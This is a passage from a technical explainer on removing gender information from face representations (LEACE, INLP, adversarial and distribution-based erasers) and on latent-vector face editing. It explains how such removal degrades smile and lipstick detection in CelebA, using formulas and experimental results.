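The effect is tiny for smiles, where the same-gender AUROC falls from 0.950 to 0.948. For lipstick, the figure is 0.395 instead of 0.065, and the same-gender AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.89. In a representation with 768 numbers, a linear detector can use many more combinations and so avoid some of the added noise.

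### The formula for cross-group pairs

The two-number example is a special case of a result by He and colleagues that applies to any linear smile score on any linearly guarded representation. Let m₁ be the average score of unsmiling men and m₀ that of unsmiling women, and suppose that a smile raises the average score by d in both groups. The average over all men is then m₁ + 0.405d, and over all women m₀ + 0.534d. Linear guardedness makes these equal, so

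m₁ − m₀ = (0.534 − 0.405) d = |β| d

Men must therefore score higher than women among both smiling and unsmiling faces, by 13% of the distance between smiling and unsmiling faces. This is true of any informative linear score that smiles raise equally in both groups.

To turn the offset into an AUROC, He and colleagues assume that the scores in each of the four groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ. Write Δ = d/σ for the separation between smiling and unsmiling faces, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. Within one gender, a smiling face scores d higher on average than an unsmiling one, so the same-gender AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2). A smiling woman scores on average only (1 − |β|)d higher than an unsmiling man, and a smiling man (1 + |β|)d higher than an unsmiling woman. Hence:

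AUROC for pairs that follow the association = Φ( (1 − |β|) Δ / √2 )

AUROC for reverse pairs = Φ( (1 + |β|) Δ / √2 )

A pair follows the association if its positive example comes from the group where the target is more common, such as a smiling woman paired with an unsmiling man. The table gives the results for an AUROC of 0.95 among faces with the same value of the removed attribute, such as gender.

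| Target and removed attribute | Size of β | Pairs that follow the association | Reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, male | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Attractive, male | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | 0.684 | 0.70 | 0.997 |
| Lipstick, male (illustrative rates) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.998 |

The gains on reverse pairs do not make up for the losses. An AUROC of 0.95 has little room to rise, and among cross-group pairs, those that follow the association always outnumber the reverse pairs. In CelebA, they make up 31% of all pairs, while reverse pairs make up 18%. With these shares, removal lowers the overall AUROC for smiles from about 0.951 for a fitted detector to 0.945.

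With the illustrative lipstick rates, 82% of all pairs consist of a woman with lipstick and a man without it, and the fitted detector's overall AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.69. A larger gap therefore does damage both by making the affected comparisons harder and by making them a larger share of all comparisons.

Linear removal does less damage when the smile signal is clearer. The uncorrected smile classifier of Liu and colleagues classified 92% of faces correctly, which in this normal model corresponds to a same-gender AUROC of about 0.98. At that level, the pairs that follow the association still have an AUROC of 0.96 after removal. As Δ grows, every AUROC in the formula approaches 1, as long as |β| is below 1. Linear removal therefore doesn't reduce the accuracy of a perfect smile detector, although complete removal does.

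He and colleagues also cover the case where smiles are easier to read in one group. Men and women then have separate separations, Δ₁ and Δ₀, and the offset in units of σ is 0.534Δ₀ − 0.405Δ₁. If the AUROC is 0.95 among women but 0.93 among men, the offset grows from 0.30 to 0.40, and the AUROC for distinguishing smiling women from unsmiling men is 0.91. Unequal readability can force an offset even when the target is equally common in both groups.

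### Why other linear methods give similar results

LEACE is one of several methods that achieve linear guardedness. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection, which removes the component of each representation along the line joining the two group averages. Spectral attribute removal, from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), drops the directions that covary most with the attribute. For a yes/no attribute, it amounts to mean projection. Iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), trains one probe after another and removes the direction each one learns.

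In the two-number example, mean projection leaves the faces on a slightly tilted line, while LEACE leaves them on a vertical one. Apart from scale, a face's position along either line is its smile value + 0.065 for men and its smile value − 0.065 for women. A newly trained smile detector therefore makes the same predictions after either method.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that the choice between projections that delete the same direction does not affect the target loss of a linear detector retrained without regularization, which is a penalty on large weights. The projections can place the remaining data differently, but an invertible linear map connects the results, and the retrained detector can adjust its weights to compensate. LEACE's minimal change therefore does not reduce the target loss for such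 a detector, and neither does SPLINCE, the paper's own variant, which preserves the representation's covariance with the target.

The choice of removal method can matter when the detector is regularized or isn't retrained. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on language models by removing a score for how stereotypically male a profession is, while trying to keep the models' use of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. The factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE and to 5.9 after spectral removal. LEACE, which changes the representation less, therefore preserved more of the model's use of factual gender without retraining, at least in this setting. The same ordering held for the two other Llama models in the experiment.

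The geometric overlap between the gender and smile directions poorly predicts the loss in smile detection. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that removing one direction orthogonally leaves another with a share 1 − ρ² of its squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. In the two-number lipstick example, mean projection keeps 86.5% of the lipstick direction's squared length, but with the noise described above, the AUROC for distinguishing women with lipstick from men without it is only 0.64. The lost length does not harm the detector, because the projection shrinks signal and noise along the remaining line equally.

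A linear map can remove the gender direction while keeping the lipstick direction at full length. LEACE does this in the noiseless example, and it leaves exactly the same offset between men and women. *Hidden not Deleted* notes that the formula describes the length of a direction, not the error of a later prediction.

### The test on 85 pairs of CelebA labels

He and colleagues tested the cross-group formula on real face representations from four image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The encoders were trained in different ways, such as by matching images with text or filling in hidden parts of a picture. The researchers used a fifth of the people in CelebA to develop their hypotheses and set aside the other 8,142, with 161,840 images, for the main experiment. Of 100 candidate label pairs, they kept the 85 that had at least 100 images of each label combination in every test set.

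They divided the data by person, so no one appeared in both training and test images. In each of five rounds, they fitted LEACE and trained detectors for the target on one set of people. They trained attackers, which are probes for the removed attribute, on a second set and tested everything on a third. The linear detectors used logistic regression, and the nonlinear ones were neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units.

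For linear detectors, the target loss from cross-group pairs averaged 0.011 to 0.014 AUROC, depending on the encoder. It was 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association (average |β| of 0.226). Cross-group pairs accounted for 76% to 80% of the total loss overall, but less than half in the most weakly associated third. The rest comes from comparisons within a group, which an actual eraser can also disturb, as the noisy gender reading does in the two-number example.

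The 85 pairs do not include smiling with male. The closest comparisons are smiling with blurry (β = −0.118), bangs with male, and mouth slightly open with male. Smiling and male would barely fall in the most strongly associated third of pairs, so the average loss for that third probably overstates the loss for this pair. The formula gives a more plausible loss of about 0.006 for a same-gender AUROC of 0.95, but this figure is calculated rather than measured.

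The owner of a dataset can make such an estimate before removing anything. For smiles, they would train a linear detector on the original representations and measure its AUROC separately among men and among women. The formula converts these two figures and the smile rates into predicted AUROCs for the cross-group pairs. The expected loss is the difference between the original and predicted cross-group AUROCs, weighted by how common each type of pair is.

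Across the 85 pairs, this advance prediction explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the measured cross-group loss (R² of 0.92 to 0.96). A straight-line fit on |β| alone explained only 41% to 53%. This gap is expected because the loss also depends on how clearly the detector separates the classes and on how many pairs are affected.

The R² is high partly because the losses vary widely, and a few strongly associated pairs can contribute a lot to it. The advance prediction was off by about 0.003 on average, roughly a quarter of the average cross-group loss. That is accurate enough to distinguish a serious loss from a minor one, but for the smiling and male pair, an error of that size would be half of the predicted loss.

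In a simulation by He and colleagues, the formula was off by 0.003 on average over 27 artificial settings when applied to the same-group AUROCs measured after removal. Skewed or heavy-tailed noise made little difference. But the formula overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029 when LEACE was fitted on only about 31 examples per coordinate. This happens because LEACE then equalizes the group averages only roughly on new data, so part of the offset never appears. The CelebA experiment used about 120 images per coordinate to fit LEACE.

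### Small neural networks lose little and recover the attribute

Small neural networks lost almost nothing. Their cross-group loss averaged between 0.0006 and 0.0017, and between 0.0010 and 0.0031 in the most associated third, which is roughly a tenth or less of the loss for linear detectors. This is probably because gender is still present in nonlinear form. A network can estimate from R' whether a face is a man's or a woman's and apply a different threshold to each, which cancels the shift.

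The attackers' results support this explanation. On the faces used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the removed attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, linear attackers reached 0.538 to 0.554, because averages estimated from one sample do not exactly match those of another. He and colleagues roughly estimate that, with the number of images they used, this sampling effect could raise the AUROC for gender to at most about 0.55. Neural-network attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same erased representations, averaged over the pairs.

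Attackers who also knew the target label did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900. After LEACE, they kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that they had on the original representations. Even linear attackers gained from knowing the target. With CLIP, they reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the most associated third. The offset explains part of this gain. Among smiling faces alone, men now score higher than women on the smile value, so a linear probe restricted to those faces can use the difference.

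A developer who expects others to use neural networks therefore gets little from LEACE, either in protection or in harm to the target.

A variant of LEACE that uses the true gender label of every face can make the nonlinear problem worse. Ordinary LEACE computes R' from R alone, so it cannot add information about gender, but the variant can because it shifts each face according to its label. For example, if R were only the smile value, 0 or 1, it would reveal little about gender. After the label-based shift, an unsmiling face would have the value 0.065 if it were a man's and −0.065 if it were a woman's, which would reveal gender exactly. EleutherAI, the research group that published the variant, warns that it can add gender information in this way and advises against training deep neural networks on the variant's output.

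## How probes and adversaries remove the wrong features

LEACE uses the averages of the two groups to calculate what to delete. Other methods train a classifier to recognize gender and then delete whatever information the classifier uses. Some of these methods remove nonlinear traces of gender that LEACE leaves behind. But a gender classifier trained on CelebA may recognize women partly by their smiles, in which case the method also deletes smile information. This loss depends on the method, unlike the minimum error under demographic parity.

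### Nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts with a linear probe for gender, which gives each number in the representation a weight and adds up the results. If ŵ is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the probe's score for a face is ŵ · R. The method subtracts the part of the representation that produces this score:

R' = R − (ŵ · R) ŵ

The old probe now gives every face a score of zero. A newly trained probe can often still predict gender from R', so the developer deletes that probe's direction too and repeats this until new probes fail.

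LEACE and mean projection delete the line between the average man and the average woman. A probe's weights usually point in a different direction, because the best weights also depend on how much each number varies within a gender. The earlier example with a noisy gender reading and a noisy smile value shows the effect. A least-squares probe for gender gives the smile value a negative weight there, 0.15 times the size of the gender reading's weight, because a smile makes it more likely that the face is a woman's. After the projection, one combination remains, apart from rescaling:

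smile value + 0.15 × gender reading

Equalizing the averages would require only 0.065, so the projection overcorrects. The AUROC for pairs of a smiling woman and an unsmiling man falls to 0.86, compared with 0.92 after LEACE. Gender also remains detectable, since men now average 0.17 higher than women on the combination. A second probe would detect that difference, and deleting its direction would leave nothing. These figures depend on the units of the two numbers, whereas LEACE's result does not. A representation with 768 numbers would still have directions left, but its probes can lead to the same mistake.

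### Why a perfect gender signal does not prevent this

The smile helps the probe in that example because the gender reading is wrong for 16% of people. A better gender reading might seem to solve the problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that even a perfect one may not. Their result concerns the maximum-margin probe, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. For gender and smiles, the assumptions are:

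1. The representation is fixed and centred on zero, and separate numbers carry gender and smile.
2. The gender numbers alone are enough for a linear rule to classify every face's gender correctly.
3. A "clean" probe uses only the gender numbers. Among the faces closest to its boundary, the smile numbers alone would also separate men from women.

The third assumption holds, for instance, if the faces whose gender is hardest to tell are unsmiling men and smiling women, whatever the expressions of the other faces.

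The proof starts from the clean probe, scaled so that the faces closest to the boundary have a score of 1 on the correct side. It then tilts the weights by a small angle θ towards the smile numbers, without changing their overall length. The score of a face closest to the boundary becomes

cos θ + k sin θ

where k is positive because, for these faces, the smile points to the correct gender. For small θ, the first term loses only about θ²/2, while the second adds about kθ, so the score rises above 1. Faces farther from the boundary had scores above 1 to begin with, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so the clean probe cannot be the maximum-margin one. Kumar and colleagues also show that if a single number carries gender, the third assumption is necessary: without it, the maximum-margin probe ignores the smile.

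Six invented faces meet the assumptions. Positive readings mean "male" and "smiling".

| Face | Gender reading | Smile reading | Smile reading after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling man, gender hard to tell | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Smiling man | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Unsmiling man, very masculine | 3 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Smiling woman, gender hard to tell | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unsmiling woman | −2 | −1 | −1.6 |
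| Smiling woman, very feminine | −3 | 1 | −0.4 |

A probe that uses only the gender reading classifies all six faces by gender correctly, with a margin of 1. The maximum-margin probe uses 2 × gender − smile instead, which increases the margin to 1.34. After INLP removes that direction, a detector that reports a smile for every reading above zero is wrong about the very masculine man and the very feminine woman. LEACE would leave smile + 0.17 × gender, which still has the correct sign for all six faces.

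CelebA probably does not meet the third assumption in such a simple form. About 40% of its men smile, presumably including some whose gender is hard to tell. But a real representation has many numbers related to expression, and with enough of them a linear rule can separate a small set of faces under almost any labelling. Real gender probes also make errors, and using smiles can reduce those errors because smiling correlates with gender. The theorem shows that a probe may use smiles even when a perfect gender signal is available, but not how much smile information a CelebA probe would delete.

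### What repeated projection does

Kumar and colleagues show that when an INLP probe gives weight to both gender and smile, the projection mixes them, so the new smile numbers depend partly on gender, as in the table. Later projections can't undo the mixing because each one discards a dimension. In the extreme case, which they consider very unlikely, the probe uses only the smile numbers, and the projection damages the smile information while leaving gender untouched.

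The other consequence is that repeated projection eventually reduces every representation to zero, as long as each new probe finds a direction that earlier probes have not covered. Each such projection shortens the representations. The six faces reach zero after two projections, because the first puts them all on a single line and the second removes that line.

Their experiments use text, but the design would also work for faces. They trained target classifiers only on examples with one value of the unwanted attribute, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. Removing the attribute should leave such a clean classifier as accurate as before. They also varied κ, the share of examples on which the two labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means the labels have no association, and 1 means they always agree. In CelebA, "smiling" agrees with "not male" for 56% of images, and "wearing lipstick" agrees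 with "not male" for 88–90%.

| Target | Attribute to remove | Accuracy of the clean classifier after repeated projection |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Random guessing, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
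| Whether an artificial sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |

On the artificial sentences, each label was perfectly predictable from its own features, but accuracy still fell to chance within 20 projections. It fell faster at higher κ.

Developers can avoid total collapse by stopping when the target accuracy starts to fall, but this can leave a classifier that relies more on the unwanted attribute. On the artificial sentences with κ = 0.8, accuracy dropped at iteration 27. By then, changing only a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal.

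The damage to smile detection would be smaller than these results suggest. The association between smiling and gender is near the weak end of the range, where projection did damage most slowly. Kumar and colleagues also kept the target classifier frozen in these runs, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a mismatch between the old classifier and the changed representation.

The experiments also undermine a popular test called amnesic probing, which deletes an attribute with INLP and treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that the classifier had been using it. The clean classifiers' accuracy fell even though they had not used the attribute. So if a smile detector gets worse after INLP removes gender, this doesn't show that the detector relied on gender. Kumar and colleagues recommend running a removal method on a clean classifier first, to check that the method does not introduce the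 dependence it is supposed to remove.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial removal changes the network that produces the representation, called the encoder, instead of editing its output. A smile classifier and a gender classifier, the adversary, both read the representation while the encoder trains:

adversary: minimize the gender loss

encoder and smile classifier: minimize the smile loss − λ × the gender loss

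The adversary learns to recognize gender, and the encoder learns to make that difficult while keeping smiles recognizable. The number λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to hiding gender. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both train at once. It passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the training signal coming back by −λ.

An adversary can also recognize gender from the target attribute itself. When the target is lipstick, which is a strong cue to gender, training pushes the encoder strongly to hide it. Smiles are a weak cue, so hiding them does little to fool the adversary.

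Even low adversary accuracy does not show that the encoder has removed gender. Kumar and colleagues consider a fixed representation followed by a trainable linear layer and compare two versions of that layer. One discards the gender numbers entirely. The other keeps some of them, which gives the target classifier a wider margin without making the adversary more accurate. The margin widens through the same tilt as before, but with the roles exchanged, so gender now helps classify the faces whose smiles are hardest to read. Under further assumptions about how closely smile and gender agree on those faces, the combined loss is also lower for the layer that keeps some gender numbers.

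The experiments compared several adversary strengths and used the most effective one. They measured reliance on the attribute by comparing a classifier with a clean one on examples that go against the association, which for faces would be smiling men and unsmiling women. On the contradiction data, adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation words but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce reliance on the attribute in the other three datasets. On the artificial sentences, adversarial training introduced some reliance on sentence length, where ordinary training had produced none.

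The probe accuracies on the contradiction data help explain why developers may miss this. After adversarial training, the accuracy of a probe for negation words stopped at about κ rather than 50%. A representation with no negation features would give the same result, because the target label alone predicts negation that well. A developer who sees a probe accuracy of κ therefore can't tell whether the removal worked.

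### SensitiveNets and a skewed CelebA sample

Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019), in *SensitiveNets*, tested adversarial removal on smiles directly. They took a network trained for face recognition and added new layers on top of its representation. A gender detector, which they retrained repeatedly, supplied the penalty for each face:

log(1 + |0.9 − P|)

P is the probability the detector assigns to one fixed answer, such as "male". The penalty is zero when P is 0.9, whether the face is a man's or a woman's, so training pushes the detector towards giving the same answer for everybody.

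The researchers deliberately trained on a skewed sample of 40,000 CelebA images. Women made up 70% of the smiling faces and men 70% of the unsmiling ones. If half of the faces were smiling, the association gap was −0.40, three times the gap in the full dataset. The 4,000 test images were half men and half women. For comparison, they also ran a method based on gradient reversal.

| | Accuracy | Smiling women recognized | Smiling men recognized | Difference |
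|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 87.5% | 93.8% | 79.3% | 14.5 points |
| Gradient reversal | 87.3% | 92.4% | 83.5% | 8.8 points |
| SensitiveNets | 88.4% | 90.9% | 84.9% | 6.0 points |

SensitiveNets more than halved the difference, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The detector missed more smiling women than before but fewer smiling men.

The rise is consistent with the losses described so far because the training sample exaggerated the link between gender and smiling. A detector that learned this link made avoidable mistakes on the more balanced test images. If the test images had been as skewed as the training images, using gender would have helped the original detector, and removal could have lowered its accuracy. The result therefore supports removal when a developer knows that the training data overstate an association, but it provides little evidence about how much removal harms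 detection when the association is the same in training and in use.

With 4,000 test images, the fall from 14.5 to 6.0 points is too large to be chance. The gain in accuracy and the lead over gradient reversal are small enough that they might be sampling error.

The effects on "attractive" were larger. SensitiveNets raised accuracy from 74.3% to 77.7%, whereas gradient reversal lowered it to 73.4%. But SensitiveNets also reversed the gap between women and men. Before, the detector recognized 92.6% of the women labelled attractive and 62.6% of the men; afterwards, it recognized 81.4% of the women and 87.5% of the men.

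SensitiveNets did not remove gender completely, at least in the version Morales and colleagues built to preserve face recognition. Newly trained classifiers still correctly predicted the gender of 65–67% of CelebA faces, down from 98–99%. On another face dataset, with equal numbers of men and women, their accuracy fell from 95–98% to 55–59%. The face-recognition version also removed ethnicity, and it lowered face-matching accuracy from 98.4% to 95.8%. Morales and colleagues don't report the same gender test for the smile version, so some of its good smile accuracy may come from remaining gender information.

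### Erasers that compare whole distributions

A developer can avoid a probe's choice of features by comparing men's and women's representations directly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

average similarity among men + average similarity among women − 2 × average similarity between men and women

The similarity of two representations is close to 1 when they are near each other and falls towards 0 with distance. With the similarity function LEOPARD uses, the measured difference between the two groups is zero only if they have the same distribution. LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes this difference as small as possible. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer allows more thorough removal but loses more information.

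LEOPARD does not train a probe, so a probe's errors cannot affect it. It also uses no target labels. If it succeeded completely, the representation would be independent of gender, and the minimum error of 5.4% would apply again. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method on text.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, can take target labels into account. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared correlations that smooth nonlinear functions can find between two variables. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. In simplified form, the encoder minimizes

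HSIC(R', gender) − τ × HSIC(R', smile)

where τ sets the importance of the smile. The full version also rewards dependence on the original representation and on the encoder's current input. HSIC combines many patterns into a single number, so the encoder could discard a weak trace of the smile without much effect on the smile term. The same trace may be stronger relative to the original representation, and the extra terms then help to preserve it. After each round of training, a separate step strengthens directions related to the target, provided that they show no dependence on the sensitive attribute.

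### Damage to correlated attributes in CelebA

MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, uses probes again but restricts the changes they guide. It trains a small neural network to predict the unwanted attribute and calculates which change to each face's representation would most affect the prediction. It then finds the most similar unedited faces and keeps only the part of the change that follows the main differences among them. The representation moves by at most a tenth of the average distance to these neighbours. The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight. Its strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the covariance step mentioned earlier.

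The restriction should stop edits from producing representations unlike those of any real face. It may not protect smiles, because smiling and unsmiling faces are both natural, so an edit can change one to the other and stay within the permitted region. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based method will fail in ways similar to INLP.

Avitan and colleagues removed each of CelebA's 40 attributes from the representations of CLIP, one of the encoders in the LEACE experiments. They measured the damage as the average loss of accuracy on the five other attributes most correlated with the removed one, or on the five least correlated. For each method, they looked for the most thorough removal that kept the damage within a limit. An attribute counts as removed if a new neural-network probe's accuracy is within half a point of the accuracy from always guessing the more common label.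 The table gives the results for the most correlated attributes.

| Damage limit | MANCE++: within limit | MANCE++: also removed | Obliviator: within limit | Obliviator: also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 of 40 | 15 | 2 of 40 | 2 |
| 3 points | 34 | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 points | 38 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 points | 40 | 36 | 34 | 34 |

MANCE++ has a large lead at the strict limits but almost none at 5 points. At the 1-point limit, INLP removed 26 attributes, more than either newer method. Many of these are rare labels such as "bald", for which always answering "no" is nearly as accurate as a good probe. INLP did badly on the common, strongly associated labels, where the probe still beat guessing by 36 points for gender and 39 for lipstick.

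The results for gender depend almost entirely on which other attributes count as damage. The next table shows how many percentage points above guessing the probe for "Male" remained. A dash means that no version of the edit stayed within the limit.

| Method | Least correlated, 1 point | Most correlated, 1 point | Most correlated, 3 points | Most correlated, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
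| INLP | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | – | 37.3 | 37.3 |

The attributes most correlated with gender are lipstick, heavy makeup, "no beard", "attractive" and "five o'clock shadow". MANCE++ stays within the 3-point limit for them only by leaving gender as detectable as LEACE does, so gender is among the 34 attributes within that limit even though the method hasn't removed it. Obliviator and MANCE++ removed gender completely when the damage test used narrow eyes, blurriness, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin. However, Avitan and colleagues note that a method could destroy the whole representation and still do well on that test.

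The experiment is also small, with 1,200 training images and 300 test images per setting. A single accuracy on 300 images has a sampling error of about two points. Averaging over five attributes reduces this error, but it is still close to the 1-point limit. The researchers chose each method's best step using the same test images as for the final results, which favours methods with many steps to choose from. LEACE had fewer than two training images per coordinate, compared with about 120 in the experiment by He and colleagues, so it may perform differently with more data.

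Smiling has a correlation of 0.14 with the male label, slightly above pale skin (0.10) and far below five o'clock shadow (0.42). Removing gender should therefore harm smile detection much less than lipstick detection, but the experiment does not measure the difference because smiling is not in either set of test attributes for gender. When smiling was the attribute to remove, MANCE++ could not stay within even a 5-point limit on smiling's closest correlates, which include high cheekbones and an open mouth.

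## What removal does to the visible face

Some models that turn faces into representations can also turn an edited representation back into a picture, which makes the side effects of removal visible. An edit meant to remove only a smile can make the face look more masculine, and one meant to change only gender can weaken the smile.

### Why a smile vector changes gender

White's smile direction, the difference between the average smiling and unsmiling faces, can be used for editing as well as probing. Adding it to a face's representation adds a smile, and subtracting it removes one. White noticed the more masculine look in the results of an online service that made such edits automatically.

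A simple model explains the side effect. Suppose that being male always adds the same list of numbers g to a representation, and that smiling always adds the list s:

representation = g × A + s × Y + individual differences

Here A is 1 for men and Y is 1 for smiling faces. Men make up 35% of smiling faces and 48% of unsmiling ones, so the average smiling face contains s and 35% of g, and the average unsmiling face contains 48% of g and no s. If the individual differences average out, then

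smile vector = s + (0.35 − 0.48) g ≈ s − 0.13 g

Subtracting this vector removes the smile and adds 0.13 g, about an eighth of the difference between a woman's face and a man's. Subtracting it twice, for a stronger effect, adds about a quarter of that difference.

A gender vector, the average man minus the average woman, contains some of the smile for the same reason:

gender vector = g + (0.40 − 0.53) s ≈ g − 0.13 s

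Moving a woman's face towards "male" therefore removes 13% of a smile, and moving a man's face towards "female" adds the same amount. With the illustrative lipstick rates used earlier, the same edit would remove 79% of the lipstick.

Mean projection removes the component along this same gender vector, so the fault visible in the pictures and the shift in the smile scores share a cause.

### Balancing the images

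White's solution was to replicate images until gender and smiling were balanced, and then to compute the averages again. If each of the four combinations counts equally, the smile vector becomes

½ (smiling men − unsmiling men) + ½ (smiling women − unsmiling women)

Each bracket compares people of the same gender, so g cancels and only s remains. In White's example pictures, removing the smile no longer made the faces look more male.

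Balancing the gender vector in the same way gives g alone, which is the right vector to use for changing how one face looks. However, deleting only g from the representations would not achieve linear guardedness, because the average man and the average woman would still differ by 0.13 s.

White also separated smiles from open mouths. In CelebA, 75% of smiling faces and 23% of unsmiling ones have an open mouth, so an unbalanced smile vector includes about half of the change from a closed mouth to an open one. With a balanced vector, White could widen a smile without opening the mouth.

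Balancing the data to keep an unwanted attribute out of a vector requires labels for that attribute. When White subtracted a "blurry" vector to sharpen images, they also became brighter, apparently because the annotators had been more likely to call dark images blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so White could not balance the data for brightness. Instead, he blurred a large set of images with a filter and subtracted the average of the originals from the average of the blurred copies. Both sets had the same faces and lighting, so only the blur differed. No comparable filter exists for gender, and a gender vector balanced for smiling can still contain unlabelled differences such as lighting or camera angle.

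### How much the smile changes in generated faces

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, measured the side effects that White had seen by eye. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces realistic pictures from lists of random numbers, trained on the high-resolution CelebA-HQ images. They generated a million faces, labelled them with an image classifier and discarded those with uncertain labels. They then drew about 1,000 faces from the rest, so that all combinations of glasses, gender, smile and age were about equally common, and took differences of averages as White had done.

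For comparison, they reproduced the method of *InterFaceGAN* (2020), which trains a linear classifier for each attribute on unbalanced faces and edits faces by moving along the classifier's weights. An optional correction subtracts from the gender direction whatever it shares with the other attributes' directions. The table shows how far each edit moved the image classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

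| Edit | Change in "male" score | Change in smile score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards male, uncorrected | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Towards male, shared part subtracted | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| Towards male, balanced faces | +0.42 | −0.04 |
| Towards smiling, uncorrected | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| Towards smiling, shared part subtracted | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| Towards smiling, balanced faces | −0.02 | +0.36 |

The uncorrected gender edit raised the male score and lowered the smile score by 12% of that amount. This is close to the 13% from the simple model, but the agreement may be partly luck because the edit used a classifier's weights rather than a difference of averages. Side effects were larger for attributes more closely tied to gender. For example, adding glasses raised the male score by 0.34 before balancing and by 0.07 afterwards.

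Balancing removed most of the gender change from the smile edit but only about a third of the smile change from the gender edit. The subtraction method left a similar amount, even though its corrected gender direction cannot change a linear smile score. Something other than the imbalance probably causes part of the remaining smile change of 0.03 to 0.04. The generator may produce fainter smiles on male faces, or the image classifier may give male faces lower smile scores even when the mouth is the same.

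Subtracting the shared part also doesn't guarantee that editing one attribute will leave others unchanged. *InterFaceGAN* examined a newer generator, StyleGAN. In one of StyleGAN's internal spaces, almost all attribute directions are already at right angles, so there is hardly anything to subtract, yet making a face older in that space still tended to add glasses.

Papers differ on how smiling relates to gender in CelebA-HQ. *InterFaceGAN* reports that smiling is almost independent of the other attributes in that dataset, and is entangled with gender only in FFHQ, another face dataset. But *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) applied attribute detectors to CelebA-HQ and found that a smaller share of men than women smile, and that a GAN trained on the dataset reproduces the difference. Both accounts are consistent with a weak correlation like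 the 0.14 in the full dataset.

### Newer face editors

Face editors have improved greatly since White's experiment, but the same errors still occur. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) compares several editors on smile removal and reports that two, HFGI and StyleRes, also change the person's gender, while four others leave part of the smile in place. *LatRef-Diff* (2026) finds that the editor VecGAN++ changes gender when used to make a person look older. These observations come from example pictures that developers chose to compare rival editors with their own. They show that the side effect persists in some recent systems, but not how often it occurs or how much of a smile a gender edit removes.

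*FairFaceGAN* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2020) trains an image editor to avoid such changes. In its examples, an earlier editor, StarGAN, changed a person's gender when it made the face more "attractive" or bald. The new editor splits its description of each face into two parts. It is trained so that a classifier can identify the attribute being edited from the first part but not from the second, which holds everything the edit should preserve. Training also penalizes differences between the original and edited faces in the features that a separate network uses to recognize gender, age and race.

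Participants in a user study gave FairFaceGAN 54% of the votes for fairness and StarGAN 11%. The target attribute was recognizable in 90.7% of FairFaceGAN's edited faces, compared with 92.1% of StarGAN's. A version of FairFaceGAN with only the second penalty also reached 92.1%, so the 1.4-point loss seems to come from splitting the description. Smiling was not among the five edited attributes, so this result may not apply to smiles.

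*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) edits individual muscle movements, such as raising the corners of the lips, in a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of image generator. It fits the linear direction for each movement while conditioning on the others, so that the direction captures what that movement adds when the others stay the same. White's replication serves the same purpose.

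### Testing a smile classifier with edited faces

Researchers who use edited faces to audit a classifier need each edit to change only one attribute. Denton and colleagues tested whether a smile classifier's output would change if the same person had different hair, more makeup or a beard. If the makeup vector also contained some smile, adding makeup would widen the smile, and the output should change. The test could not distinguish this correct change from an error caused by the makeup itself.

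Before fitting each attribute's vector, the researchers made sure that smiling faces were equally common among the images with and without that attribute. They also balanced the male label, to separate attributes such as makeup and beards from one another. For each vector, they inferred the representations of 800 images with the attribute and 800 without it, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Then they moved generated faces along the resulting direction and recorded the smile classifier's score.

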